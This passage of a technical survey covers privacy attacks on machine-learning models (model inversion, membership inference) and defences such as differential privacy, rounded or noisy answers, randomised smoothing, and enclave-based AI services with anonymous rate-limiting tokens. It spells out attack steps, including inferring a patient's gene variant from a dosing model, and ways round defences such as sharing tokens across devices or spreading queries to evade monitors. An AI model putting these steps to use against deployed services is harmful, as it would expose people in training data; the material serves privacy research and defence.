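Van der Maaten and Hannun compared the two approaches with a total budget of 1. For private prediction, they used Dwork and Feldman's voting scheme, with 256 models for the digits and 16 for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles.

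| Test | δ | When private training did better |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, linear models | 0 | from about 80 queries |
| MNIST digits, linear models | 0.00001 | at least as good at every budget tested |
| CIFAR-10, deep network | 0.00001 | from about 5 queries |

Loss perturbation, which adds a random term to the training objective, did best in the first row, and DP-SGD did best on CIFAR-10. Voting did best when it had to answer only a few queries or had little training data. Van der Maaten and Hannun suspect that their simple privacy accounting put voting at a disadvantage, and that PATE's accounting might narrow the gap. Both approaches reduced accuracy considerably on CIFAR-10. Even with a privacy budget of 5, the best private model was at least 30% less accurate than the ordinary one, which reached 86.6%.

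In PATE, Papernot and colleagues use the teachers to label a limited number of public pictures, not to answer customers, and then train a final model, the student, on those labels. The privacy loss stops growing once the student is trained, so this is also a form of private training. Their MNIST student reached 98.00% accuracy with a total budget of 2.04, compared with 97% at a budget of 8 for the earlier DP-SGD result they cite. They warn that their student comparison started from a better ordinary model. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) cites a separate comparison by Uniyal and colleagues that also found PATE more accurate than DP-SGD at the same budget.

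These results don't contradict van der Maaten and Hannun, because their voting models answered every customer query directly, while the student needed only 100 labels for MNIST. But the student also needs public pictures of the same kind as the private ones. These are easy to find for digits, but a student for the company's face model would need pictures of Anna and her colleagues that aren't private.

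### Language models

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and private prediction treats each token as a separate release. At ε = 0.01 per token, a 500-token reply has a total ε of about 1.1. Two such replies have a total ε of 1.6, the same as 1,000 face checks.

Methods for language models therefore use a public model for as much of the answer as possible. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani survey the main ones:

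- SubMix trains several models on separate parts of the private text and mixes their predictions with those of a public model. It relies more on the private models when they agree.
- PMixED moves each private model's predictions towards the public model's until the difference is within a set limit, then averages them. When a fixed budget has to cover more tokens, the limit gets tighter and the output becomes more like the public model's.
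- AdaPMixED adds accounting that depends on the actual queries, which lowers the cost when the queries are suitable.

*Differentially Private Next-Token Prediction of Large Language Models* (2024) introduced PMixED as a way to take advantage of customers seeing only a model's predictions. An enclave makes it more realistic to assume this when the model runs on someone else's machine.

Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani propose a different trade-off, based on PAC privacy, which sets the noise by how much the output varies across the datasets that could have been used, rather than by the worst possible change, as differential privacy does. They made 128 overlapping selections from the private text, with each record in exactly half of them, and trained a small add-on to a public model for each selection. One selection is secretly the real one. At each token, all 128 models vote, and the system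 adds noise only if they disagree. T tokens can reveal at most b·T of information about which selection is real, where b is the budget per token.

With b = 2⁻³² and T = 1 million tokens, membership inference provably succeeds at most 51.08% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is consistent with the standard bound of 50% + √(b·T/2). On a collection of Wikipedia text, the system kept 74% of the improvement that private training text gave over the public model. In a comparison with PMixED under the same limit on membership inference, the system kept 98% of the possible improvement at every length tested, from 100 to a million tokens. PMixED kept at most 56%, and between 1% and 3% at a million tokens.

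The experiments used GPT-2-small, an old and very small model. The new method also gives a weaker guarantee. It protects which half of the records the model used, but not the text of those records. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani tested this by forcing versions of the model to memorise a marker string. Membership inference on the string did no better than chance, yet the system still printed it at essentially the same rate whether or not the real version had memorised it. This kind of privacy therefore doesn't prevent training-data extraction. Differential privacy with a small budget would limit extraction of a string that appears in only one record, because the system would have to be almost as likely to print the string without that record.

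*DP-Fusion* (Thareja, Nakov and colleagues, 2025), another method with a similar name, limits how much sensitive words in a user's prompt can influence the answer, for example when a model rewrites a document that contains personal details. It protects the document in the prompt but not the records the model learned from.

Private training also works for language models, but it lowers their quality. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a language model pretrained with DP-SGD that scored about as well on standard tests as an older GPT-2 model of similar size. The developers conclude that private training currently produces models about as useful as non-private ones from roughly five years earlier.

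A company can also use private prediction to write a fixed amount of synthetic text and then use that text freely. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) describes a procedure that puts private examples into many parallel prompts, combines the models' predictions for the next token with noise, adds the chosen token to every prompt and repeats. Only generating the text uses the privacy budget, as with PATE's student. *Privacy Preserving In-Context-Learning Framework for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that text produced by private prediction substantially improved a model's performance when it served as examples in the prompt, but that the approach still performs worse than private fine-tuning, which further trains an existing model on private data.

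## How much do coarser or noisier answers reduce reconstruction in experiments?

A differential privacy guarantee strong enough to protect the company's face model would either ruin its accuracy or use up the query allowance within days. Less disruptive changes to the answers carry no such guarantee, so only experiments can show how much they help.

### Rounded scores

Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart tested their 2015 face reconstruction attack on a service that returned rounded scores. They concluded that a service could avoid such attacks with almost no loss of usefulness.

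Rounding hides small changes. Suppose an attacker alters one patch of a picture and the model's score for Anna rises from 0.412 to 0.419. If the service rounds to the nearest 0.05, it returns 0.40 both times, and the attacker can't tell whether the change helped.

Later attacks that search a face generator change the whole face at each step, which can move the score by far more than 0.05. Rounding also hides no more than returning only the name would, and the label-only attack BREP-MI works even in that case. So the 2015 result shows only that rounding stops a weak attack.

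*One Parameter Defense* (Ye, Shen and colleagues, 2022) lists two related measures that researchers proposed against membership inference: returning only the few highest scores, and raising the softmax temperature, which evens out the probabilities.

### Returning only the name

A service that returns only the top name hides every score. In Liu and Zhu's comparison, this protected faces far less than palmprints. An attacker who sees only names also needs several times as many queries as SMILE does. For a face model, the need for extra queries probably protects the company more than the attacker's slightly lower success rate does, if the company also caps queries.

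The enclave can still use the scores it withholds from customers. For example, it could return "Anna" only when her score is above 0.9 and "unknown" otherwise, so that the door opens only for confident matches. This would probably also slow BREP-MI, which can't start until the model labels a generated face "Anna", but none of these experiments measured that effect.

Hiding the model's scores doesn't reliably protect a single sensitive entry in a table of personal records. *Are Your Sensitive Attributes Private?* (2022) describes an attacker who knows a person's correct label and everything in their record except one entry, such as a yes-or-no answer. The attacker submits the record once with "yes" and once with "no". If the model predicts the correct label for only one version, the attacker picks the answer in that version. Scores help the attacker only when both versions, or neither, give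 the correct label.

An attacker can also use labels to estimate the hidden scores. *Label-only Model Inversion Attack* (2022) calculates confidence vectors from how often the model's labels are wrong, then inverts those vectors. It also proposes a defence in which the model returns a random label with a small probability.

In tests on handwritten digits and the FaceScrub celebrity photographs, the reconstructions got worse as p rose from 1% to 3% to 5%, and some of the digits became hard to identify. The defence worked in some situations and did little in others.

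In *Robust Privacy* (2026), researchers at 360 AI Security Lab ran the BREP-MI attack against a face-recognition model that returned a wrong name about 5% of the time. This noise reduced attack accuracy from 73% to 71% and the model's own accuracy from 100% to 95.4%.

BREP-MI's design explains why so few errors hardly matter. The attack enlarges its sphere only when the model labels all 32 points around a face "Anna". With 5% of labels wrong, a set of 32 points that should all be labelled "Anna" gets 32 correct labels about 19% of the time (0.95³²). The attacker therefore needs about five tries on average, and the attack allows up to 1,000 rounds at each radius. With a quarter of labels wrong, only one such set in 10,000 would get 32 correct labels. That would stop the standard attack in most cases, but it would also lock honest employees out of their laptops a quarter of the time. An attacker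 could respond by accepting 20 matches out of 32, or by sending several near-copies of each query and taking the most common answer.

### MLCapsule's noise rule

Hanzlik and colleagues built a gentler change into MLCapsule. Their rule mixes each confidence vector with the class distribution, the share of the training data that belongs to each class, and mixes more strongly when the model is confident:

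α = 1 − H(P) / log k

P′ = (1 − cα) · P + cα · T

P is the original vector, P′ is the vector the customer sees, T is the class distribution, and k is the number of classes. H(P) is the entropy, which measures how evenly the probabilities are spread. It is 0 when one class has all the probability, which makes α 1, and log k when all classes are equally likely, which makes α 0. The company chooses c, between 0 and 1, to set the overall strength.

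Take c = 0.5 and three equally common classes. For the vector (0.90, 0.05, 0.05):

1. The entropy is 0.394 and log 3 is 1.099, so α = 1 − 0.359 = 0.641.
2. The weight on the class distribution is cα = 0.32.
3. The top score becomes 0.68 × 0.90 + 0.32 × 0.333 = 0.72, and each of the others becomes 0.14.

An undecided vector such as (0.40, 0.30, 0.30) comes out almost exactly as it went in.

Hanzlik and colleagues designed the rule to defend against membership inference. Models tend to be more confident about pictures they trained on, so an attacker can guess that a picture with a low-entropy answer was in the training set. They trained an image network on half of CIFAR-100, which contains small photographs in 100 classes, and measured the attack by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random training picture above a random other picture (0.5 for guessing). The AUC was 0.97 without the rule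 and fell to almost 0.5 as c approached 0.5. The top labels stayed the same, the score of the correct class moved by less than 0.25, and the rule added 0.026 milliseconds per query.

The labels stay the same because CIFAR-100's classes are equally common. If the second class made up 80% of the training data and the other two 10% each, the near tie (0.48, 0.47, 0.05) would become about (0.44, 0.51, 0.06), and the customer would get a different name. A company with many photographs of some employees and few of others should use equal shares for T instead.

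#### Why it would do little against inversion

Hanzlik and colleagues didn't test the rule against inversion, but the rule would probably do little against it. BREP-MI uses only the top name, which the rule doesn't change. SMILE trains its surrogate on the model's answers to randomly generated faces. The model should be unsure about most of these faces, so the rule would barely change their scores.

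In the three-class example, a real score of 0.80 comes out as 0.70 and 0.90 as 0.72, but 1.00 comes out as 0.67. The visible score therefore rises until the real score reaches about 0.90. An attacker who searches by raising Anna's score would see it start to fall only after finding a face that the model already classifies as Anna with high confidence.

The rule can also be partly undone. If the classes are equally common, each published vector can come from at most two original ones, and anyone who knows c can calculate both. Publishing the enclave's code for customers to check might reveal c.

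The rule involves no randomness, so it isn't differential privacy, although Hanzlik and colleagues call it noise. Suppose removing one photograph of Anna from the training data would change an answer from 0.7184 to 0.7183. Someone who could work out both values would know from a single query whether the model had been trained on the photograph, which differential privacy is meant to prevent.

### Reshaping scores to defeat a particular attacker

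Other defences target a specific attack, in which someone trains a network to turn confidence vectors back into pictures. Zhou and colleagues describe one where the company trains such a network itself and uses it to find the change to each answer's scores that makes the reconstruction worst. A label modifier then keeps the original name on top, so the model loses no accuracy. Another defence, the purifier, passes every vector through a second network that makes the vectors for different pictures more alike. *Privacy Leakage on DNNs* (2024) also covers SSD, which adjusts the model's raw outputs so that they reveal as little as possible about the input.

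These experiments tested the defences against a weak attack. In Kahla and colleagues' tests, an attack of this kind almost always failed even with no defence, so stopping it is little evidence that a defence would stop SMILE or a genetic search. An attacker could also train a new network on the altered scores, and defences that leave the top name unchanged can't affect a label-only attack, which uses only that name.

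Ye and colleagues use a differential privacy mechanism to randomise the scores, with the privacy budget as the only setting. Their method always keeps the scores in the same order, so the model loses no accuracy and the company doesn't have to train anything new. They state the privacy guarantee with respect to the model, and it can't generally extend to the training records. If including one photograph in the training data decides whether the model ranks Anna above Ben for some picture, an answer that always preserves the order reveals whether that photograph was included. The inversion attack they consider rebuilds the picture a customer submitted, so it threatens customers more than the people in the training data.

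### Robust Privacy: averaging over noisy copies

Robust Privacy adds noise to the input. The service makes N copies of each picture it receives, adds Gaussian noise of scale σ to every pixel value of each copy, classifies the copies, and returns the most common name. Researchers originally used this technique, called randomised smoothing, to protect models against adversarial examples. Small changes to the picture rarely change the most common name, so an attacker who makes them learns less.

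The researchers tested it against BREP-MI on a face model of 1,000 people from CelebA. They attacked 100 of those people, and a separate classifier judged the reconstructions. With N = 100:

| Protection | Attack accuracy | Model accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 100% |
| Robust Privacy, σ = 0.03 | 44% | 100% |
| Robust Privacy, σ = 0.05 | 21% | 98.4% |
| Robust Privacy, σ = 0.06 | 17% | 95.0% |
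| Robust Privacy, σ = 0.08 | 8% | 81.6% |
| DP-SGD (private training), least noise | 44% | 97.3% |
| DP-SGD, more noise | 17% | 61.7% |
| Wrong name about 5% of the time | 71% | 95.4% |

The paper's main result is that attack accuracy fell to 4% at σ = 0.10, but the model's own accuracy at that setting was presumably below the 81.6% it reached at σ = 0.08. A setting of σ = 0.05 looks more useful for a real service.

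At σ = 0.08, going from 10 copies to 100 raised the model's accuracy from 78.3% to 81.6% and cut attack accuracy from 12% to 8%. The company has to do more computation, though. If one face check takes 20 milliseconds, 100 take two seconds, unless a GPU can process them together.

The method could reduce accuracy more on new photographs, such as those taken in bad light by a door camera, than it did in this test. The unprotected model correctly identified the person in all 1,000 test pictures, which is unusually good for a model that distinguishes 1,000 people, so some of those pictures may have been in its training data.

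#### What the guarantee covers

Robust Privacy comes with a theorem. If the most common name has a probability of at least p_A among noisy copies and every other name at most p_B, then no change to the picture smaller than

R = (σ/2) · [ Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ]

can change the answer. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. Someone who sees the answer can't tell the submitted picture from any other within distance R, except with an advantage of at most half the chance that the estimate of p_A and p_B was wrong. The researchers allowed a 1% chance of error, so a guess between two such pictures is right at most 50.5% of the time.

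This protects the picture somebody submits. The researchers also tested it on records, using a model trained on medical insurance data to flag high-risk patients. They gave an attacker everything about a patient except their age. From a "high-risk" answer, the attacker could narrow the age to a median range of 23.5 years. With the strongest smoothing, the range grew to 30 years and the model's accuracy fell from 100% to 84.2%.

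The theorem guarantees much less for training photographs. With σ = 0.05, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the certified radius R is 0.064. A colour picture of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 values, and if they run from 0 to 1, shifting each by 0.0006 is enough to leave the protected neighbourhood. That is much less than one step of 8-bit colour, which is 0.004. BREP-MI compares whole generated faces that almost certainly differ by far more than R, so the certified radius probably isn't what stopped it. Smoothing may instead have moved the boundaries between names to places where the attack's search works badly.

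If so, a modified attack might recover some of the loss, as happened when Smith and colleagues adapted white-box attacks to training-time defences. The researchers ran BREP-MI only with its recommended settings.

The Robust Privacy paper also tests model stealing from labels, which its method isn't meant to stop. On CIFAR-10, the stolen copy became less accurate only as the protected model did. LOKT, another label-only attack, reconstructs faces from a stolen copy, so a company that adopts smoothing can't assume the 21% figure holds for every label-only attack.

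### Differential privacy and the warfarin patients

A year before the face attack, Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014) measured the effect of differential privacy on inversion, and its drawbacks, in *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*. They studied models that predict a patient's dose of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The right dose can differ tenfold between patients, and variants of two genes, VKORC1 and CYP2C9, explain much of the difference. Too low a dose can lead to a stroke, and too high a dose to uncontrolled bleeding.

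They trained a linear model on 2,644 patients and kept 853 others for testing. The attacker has the model, a patient's stable dose and some background information, and wants the patient's gene variant. The attack goes as follows:

1. List every combination of the unknown details that fits what the attacker already knows.
2. Run each combination through the model to get a predicted dose.
3. Give each combination a weight that is larger when the predicted dose is close to the real one and when the combination is common among patients.
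4. Add up the weights for each gene variant and choose the heaviest.

Model inversion predicted VKORC1 correctly up to 58% of the time, compared with 36% for guessing without the model. It did only about 5% worse than a model trained specifically to predict that gene. For CYP2C9, it did no better than guessing.

A query limit doesn't help here, because an attacker who knows everything else about the patient needs at most 18 queries to try each of the three VKORC1 genotypes with each of the six CYP2C9 genotypes.

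The attack was about 4% more accurate for patients in the training data than for others. Most of its advantage over guessing therefore came from the general link between gene and dose, which differential privacy isn't designed to hide.

Fredrikson and colleagues then trained 100 private models at each privacy budget (ε) of 0.25, 1, 5, 20 and 100. With private linear regression at ε of 1 or less, the attacker couldn't predict the gene accurately, but this protection quickly disappeared as ε rose. A second method, which trained models on a private synthetic version of the data, leaked more, and for VKORC1 the attack beat guessing at every budget.

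The study simulated a clinical trial to measure how privacy protection would affect patients' health. It drew patients from the test group and set a starting dose for each by three methods: the standard fixed dose of 10 mg a day, the ordinary genetic model, and a private genetic model. It then used a model of the body's response to warfarin to predict each patient's blood clotting over 90 days, with the dose adjusted at simulated clinic visits. Finally, it used published statistics to convert the clotting levels into risks of stroke, bleeding and death.

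At ε of 5 or less, patients dosed by the private models had up to 1.26 times the risk of patients given the fixed dose, which uses no genetic data and so leaks none. The private models seemed to do better than the fixed dose only at ε of 20 or more, where the attack worked about as well as on an ordinary model.

This is probably because the attacker and the doctor both rely on the link between gene and dose, so noise that hides it from one hides it from the other. Fredrikson and colleagues suggested that where privacy and usefulness conflict this directly, strict control over who may use the model could be the best answer. An enclave can enforce such control on a clinic's own computer.

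*Approximating Functions with Approximate Privacy for Applications in Signal Estimation and Learning* describes a newer way to train private regression models and reports an improvement over the 2014 method on the same patient data. It would take another simulated trial to show that patients would benefit.

### Inverting privately trained image models

Tests on neural networks mostly used handwritten digits, with mixed results.

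*The Secret Revealer* tested white-box inversion with a generator and reported that differential privacy was "of little avail". According to the summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021), the attack recovered private information from digit models even under strong privacy guarantees, and a stricter guarantee made no difference. The attacker's generator was trained only on public images of digits other than the one it reconstructed.

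*GAMIN* (2019) introduces a black-box attack and tests it on a small network trained with DP-SGD at ε = 2.9 and δ = 0.00001. The attack still succeeded against this network, which classified 89% of test digits correctly, about ten percentage points below an ordinary digit classifier.

*Differentially Private Data Generative Models* (2018) gives a counterexample with DP-AuGM, a method that trains a generative model privately, at ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, and then trains the classifier on data from that model. Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart's 2015 attack could no longer reconstruct the digit 0 from the classifier's scores. Another method in the paper, DP-VaeGM, didn't stop the attack reliably. The attack was weak and the target was a one-layer network, so this doesn't show that DP-AuGM would resist an attack that searches with a generator.

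The DP-SGD results in the Robust Privacy table come from a harder task, a face model of 1,000 people. DP-SGD cut attack accuracy from 73% to 44% with little harm to the model, but the privacy budgets ranged from 3.25 million to 115 million, which is too large for a meaningful guarantee. The added noise may have just given the model worse features to invert, and any protection it gave would need testing against each new attack.

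The attacks on digit models recovered the general shape of each digit, which differential privacy doesn't try to hide, so their success doesn't mean it failed. MNIST has about 6,000 training images of each digit, and removing any one of them doesn't change the general shape of a 0. A private model that can still tell a 0 from an 8 has to capture that shape. Under the theorem in *The Secret Revealer*, a private model that keeps its predictive power also remains vulnerable to inversion.

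### The theoretical limit on rebuilding one record

In *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022) consider an attacker who has the model's weights and every training record except one, and tries to reconstruct the missing record. The attack succeeded against ordinary image classifiers, but they showed that differential privacy can prevent it with little loss of accuracy.

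The basic limit follows from the definition. If an attacker would guess the record with probability p from a model that never saw it, then

Pr[success] ≤ e^ε · p + δ

For an attacker choosing between ten candidates, p is 0.1. The limit on the attacker's chance of success is then 27% at ε = 1, but at ε = 2.9 it exceeds 100% and is useless. For an attacker reconstructing an exact photograph, p might be one in a million, and even ε = 10 limits the chance to about 2%. Values of ε far too large to prevent membership inference can therefore still prevent exact reconstruction.

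Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023), in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD*, derived a limit on reconstruction specific to DP-SGD and built an attack that came close to it. They found that training settings with the same ε can allow quite different rates of reconstruction, so ε alone is a rough guide to the risk.

### Record-level and person-level protection

These limits depend on p, the attacker's chance of success without the record, which isn't small for Anna because the company trained on 100 photographs of her. Suppose an attacker can reconstruct a recognisable face 60% of the time from a model trained on 99 of them. With a record-level budget of ε = 0.1, adding the last photograph can raise this to at most 66%. Each photograph is strongly protected, but Anna's face is still exposed because the attack recovers what the photographs have in common.

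Person-level protection is defined by comparing a model trained on all of Anna's photographs with one trained on none. If an attacker would produce her face 0.5% of the time by luck, protection at ε = 0.1 limits the attacker's success rate to about 0.55%.

To get this from DP-SGD, the company would choose people instead of photographs at random for each batch, combine the gradients from all of each person's photographs, limit the length of each combined gradient, and then add enough noise to hide a whole person's contribution. With 20,000 photographs of 200 people, the noise is added to a sum of at most 200 contributions instead of 20,000, so it can be up to 100 times larger in relation to what the model is learning.

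Another obstacle, besides the noise, is that a model can't both recognise Anna reliably and give her strong person-level protection. That protection would suit a model that estimates age from a photograph. Such a model would work almost as well without Anna in its training data, and inverting its answer for "40" should give a typical face of that age.

### The measures side by side

| Measure | Tested by | Attack tested | Effect on the attack | Cost |
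|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounded scores | Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart | Inversion, 2015 method | Avoidable | Almost none |
| Name only | Liu and Zhu | Inversion, labels against scores | Faces 58% to 52%, palmprints 54% to 20%, irises 91% to 66% | Customers lose the scores |
| Mixing with the class distribution, c near 0.5 | Hanzlik and colleagues | Membership inference | AUC 0.97 to about 0.5 | Less exact scores, same names |
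| Wrong name about 5% of the time | *Robust Privacy* | Inversion, label-only | 73% to 71% | Accuracy 100% to 95.4% |
| Majority over 100 noisy copies, σ = 0.05 | *Robust Privacy* | Inversion, label-only | 73% to 21% | Accuracy 100% to 98.4%, 100 classifications per query |
| DP-SGD, ε in the millions | *Robust Privacy* | Inversion, label-only | 73% to 44%, or to 17% with more noise | Accuracy 100% to 97.3%, or to 61.7% |
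| DP-SGD, ε = 2.9 | *GAMIN* | Inversion of digits, black-box | Attack still succeeded | Accuracy 89% |
| Private linear regression, ε ≤ 1 | Fredrikson and colleagues | Inferring a patient's gene variant | No accurate prediction | Patients' risk up to 1.26 times that of a fixed dose |

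## Do confidential AI services in use limit inversion, and can they monitor queries they cannot read?

Commercial services that run AI models in enclaves mostly protect customers' queries, not the people in the training data. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac, hides each request from Apple. A design by the AI developer Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs also hides the model's weights. Google's Private AI Compute, Meta's Private Processing and Microsoft's confidential inferencing are built on the same principle. Apple's service is useful to study because two university teams reverse-engineered its client software in 2026 and compared it with the published design.

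### What the services protect, and from whom

*Private Cloud Compute*, Apple's 2024 post introducing the service, describes how an iPhone encrypts a request so that only servers running approved code can open it. The phone first checks each server's attested software against a public log that nobody can rewrite unnoticed. The server deletes the request after answering and has no remote login for staff. A relay run by another company hides the user's internet address from Apple's servers.

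Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced in June 2026 that new workloads would also run on Google Cloud. Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* (2026) describes the hardware there, which combines Intel TDX, Nvidia GPUs and a Google security chip. Apple keeps a permanent list of every Google machine in the fleet. For components that could leak user data, it also relies on at least two independent vendors to vouch for the software. Both measures should make it harder to pass off one compromised processor as a trusted server. Apple planned to phase in all the protections over the summer.

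Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) presents a reference design, not a running service. The design uses the attested key release described earlier to let a cloud provider run a model without being able to copy it. Protecting users' data is a separate option.

The key service's policy is the weak point. If the service runs under the model owner's ordinary cloud account, an intruder with the administrator's login can edit the policy and decrypt the weights without attacking any hardware. The owner can instead run the key service on its own machine or inside the enclave. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also recommend logging every use of the key and, for risky models, keeping the key service offline until a server has to load the weights.

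They also deal with leftover copies of the weights. Training normally leaves unencrypted weights on the owner's machines, and a thief who finds them does not need to break into the enclave. The owner can destroy these copies once the encrypted version is ready, or train the model in an enclave from the start.

Neither document describes a defence against model inversion. The closest measure in use is Apple's daily limit. Hackett (2026), in *Limits Coming to Apple Intelligence and Siri AI for Those Without iCloud+*, quotes an Apple support page that gives the reason as "a high-quality, reliable experience for everyone". The limits apply per device and per feature, and cover other companies' apps that use Apple's server models. Gizchina's *Siri AI Gets a Daily Limit in iOS 27.3 Beta* (2026) reports that a paid plan raises the limit two- to twentyfold, and that Apple hasn't said how large the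 free allowance is. Because customers can pay to raise the limit, it gives people in the training data little protection.

| | Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design |
|---|---|---|
| State in 2026 | Running, and expanding to Google Cloud | Reference design from June 2025 |
| What it hides, and from whom | Requests from Apple and the data centre, and the sender's identity from the servers | Weights from the cloud provider, and optionally users' data from the provider and the model owner |
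| Weights | Protected against tampering, secrecy not described | Encrypted outside the enclave |
| Query limit | Daily, size not disclosed | None specified |
| Misuse filter | None described | None specified |
| Noise in answers | None described | None specified |

### Why hidden queries are hard to monitor

Monitors that look for a pattern need access to a query's contents and to the same customer's earlier queries. Code in the enclave can read the current query, because the model needs it in readable form, but access to the earlier ones is harder to provide.

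Apple's servers encrypt their working storage under a random key that changes at every restart, so a server can't read anything it stored before the restart. Each phone also encrypts its request for only a few servers, and the system that picks them doesn't know who is asking. If the company ran its face model this way on 1,000 servers, each server would receive about three or four of the 3,500 queries an attacker using SMILE would send, and would then delete them. Apple spreads requests out so that an intruder who takes over one server can't collect one person's requests, but this also stops an honest operator from collecting an attacker's.

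Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that users should be able to confirm that the enclave uses their data only for essential inference and doesn't save it in a form that someone could read later. A monitor that stores a month of queries would conflict with that suggestion, unless users accept that only the enclave can open the history.

A service that keeps no record of past queries could still run checks that examine one input or answer at a time, such as a detector for generated faces or a filter that compares an answer with the private training text. It could not run PRADA or Blacklight, which compare new queries with old ones.

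### Counting queries without knowing the customer

Apple can still limit how often an anonymous customer sends requests. The customer's device collects tokens in advance and uses them to make requests. Each token is a random number that Apple has signed. The method depends on a blind signature, meaning that Apple signs the number without seeing it.

The signer has a public key (n, e) and a secret exponent d. To get a signature on a number m, the device picks a random number r and sends

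b = m · rᵉ mod n

where "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. The signer returns

s′ = bᵈ mod n = mᵈ · r mod n

The device divides by r to get s = mᵈ mod n, a valid signature on m. Anyone can verify it by checking that sᵉ mod n equals m.

A small example shows what the signer learns. Take n = 33, e = 3 and d = 7, and let the device choose m = 5 and r = 2. The device calculates 5 × 2³ = 40, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 7. The signer calculates 7⁷ mod 33 and returns 28. The device halves this to get 14, and 14³ = 2,744 leaves a remainder of 5, which matches m. The signer has seen 7 and 28 but later sees only 5 and 14. With real keys, which have hundreds of digits, it can't connect the two pairs.

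Apple uses this step twice, as Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, explain:

1. The device identifies itself to Apple's identity service, which checks that it may use the service and blind-signs a long-lived token. Each token belongs to one user on one device.
2. The device sends the long-lived token through the relay to a separate token service. This service can't tell whose token it is, but it can recognise the same token when it comes back.
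3. The token service blind-signs a batch of one-time tokens. It enforces the limit here, by refusing further batches when the allowance runs out. It can also block a long-lived token altogether.
4. The device attaches a one-time token to each encrypted request. A gateway checks the token without being able to read the request.
5. The server decrypts the request, finds the long-lived token inside it as well, and answers.

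The identity service can therefore identify the customer but receives no requests, and the token service can count the one-time tokens a pseudonym collects but can't read the requests. Only the server receives a request together with a pseudonym. Apple put the long-lived token on the server so that it could act against abuse in future, but has said that it doesn't currently use the token for this.

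Two kinds of token are necessary because one-time tokens alone can't limit how much each client uses the service. *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for ARC* (2026), a draft from the internet standards body IETF, notes that nothing links one client's repeated requests for such tokens. Apple's long-lived token links them, but it also gives each device a pseudonym.

The draft is part of work on anonymous rate-limited credentials, which avoid the pseudonym. In these schemes, a client receives one credential and can show it a fixed number of times per period. Each showing looks unrelated to the others, but a client that exceeds the limit has to repeat one, and the service recognises the repeat. Customers get more privacy and a monitor gets even less information, since the service couldn't tell that 900 queries came from one person.

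#### How strict the limit is

Dittmar and colleagues found that one long-lived token allowed about 1,000 requests a day. A slower check deactivated a token for one to two months when they sent 400 consecutive requests a day. They suspect that Apple periodically scans how often each token collects new batches. *Too Private to Tell* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured the daily allowance as several million tokens of text. Both teams ran their tests before the limits in the November beta.

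If the company's face model had the same limits, an attacker could send SMILE's 3,500 queries in four days, or in 12 days at a cautious 300 a day, so the daily limit is far too loose to stop inversion. The slower check is more interesting because it detects heavy use over weeks from query counts, without anyone reading the queries.

A stricter version could cap the number of queries a device can send over its lifetime. The identity service identifies each device, so it could issue each one at most ten long-lived tokens, and the token service could issue 100 one-time tokens for each long-lived token. The device would then have 1,000 queries in total, and neither service could link it to the queries it had sent.

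### What the tokens cannot do

A token scheme counts queries but can't compare them, so it can't keep a history of similar ones. Counting also doesn't help much against training-data extraction, which may need only one answer.

The scheme also sets allowances per device, not per person. Whoever holds a token can use it, and both university teams found ways to draw on more than one device's allowance. Apple confirmed the weakness that Zhou and colleagues reported, and the researchers consider Apple's fix in macOS 26.2 closely related to one of their own proposals. They conclude that hiding identities doesn't stop people from passing tokens around, and that a service has to bind each token cryptographically to its rightful user without revealing who that user is.

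The pseudonym may not last long enough for the enclave to detect a slow attack either. Apple's tokens have no expiry date but stop working when Apple retires the key that signed them. Zhou and colleagues saw long-lived tokens last at least several days and one-time tokens about 12 hours. If the enclave kept a query history under each long-lived token, the history would start again with every new token, so an attacker who spread 3,500 queries over five weeks might appear as several unrelated customers.

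### What a monitor could store and report

A company could still have the enclave keep a history of each customer's queries. If the enclave reduced each face to a 512-byte fingerprint and filed it under the customer's pseudonym, a month of history at 100 queries a day would take about 1.5 MB per customer, or 1.5 TB for a million customers. That is a modest amount of storage, but anyone who broke into the enclave would get the fingerprints of all the faces customers had recently submitted.

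The customer's device could instead store the encrypted history and send it with every query, so that the history doesn't build up on the server. To prevent rollback, the service would still have to store a counter for each pseudonym.

Privacy also depends on what the monitor may send out. Apple lets only logs and metrics in a fixed, audited form leave its servers, and several layers of review are meant to keep user data out of them. Even a yes-or-no alarm can breach privacy. If an operator changed the monitor to raise the alarm at any mention of a certain illness, each alarm would reveal medical information about a pseudonymous user.

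The enclave can refuse the query and report nothing, but then the operator won't know that an attack is under way. It could also report how many devices raised alarms each day. If each device can raise the total by at most one, Laplace noise of scale 10 makes a day's total differentially private with a budget of 0.1. The noise has a standard deviation of about 14, which is small compared with a total of 1,000 devices, but a month of daily reports would use a budget of 3 by simple addition.

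Putting the offender's pseudonym on the blocklist reveals more, because the operator learns that this pseudonym set off the monitor, though it still has no name or pictures. Sending the queries to a human reviewer would be the best way to catch mistakes, but it would disclose what the service promised to hide.

False alarms are a bigger problem when nobody is allowed to look at the evidence. If an enclave blocked a customer for a month, as Apple's slower check can, the customer could not appeal to anyone able to see what happened.

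### Whether users can check the monitor

Users have to know what the monitor does before they can trust it. Apple publishes the software images for each production build, and phones send data only to servers whose software is in the log. The images may appear up to 90 days after the log entry, so a new monitor could run for weeks before outsiders could examine it. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* also describes a virtual copy of a server for testing and rewards for reporting flaws. Apple (2026) reports on its controls over the system that prepares servers for use, covering the year to April 2026.

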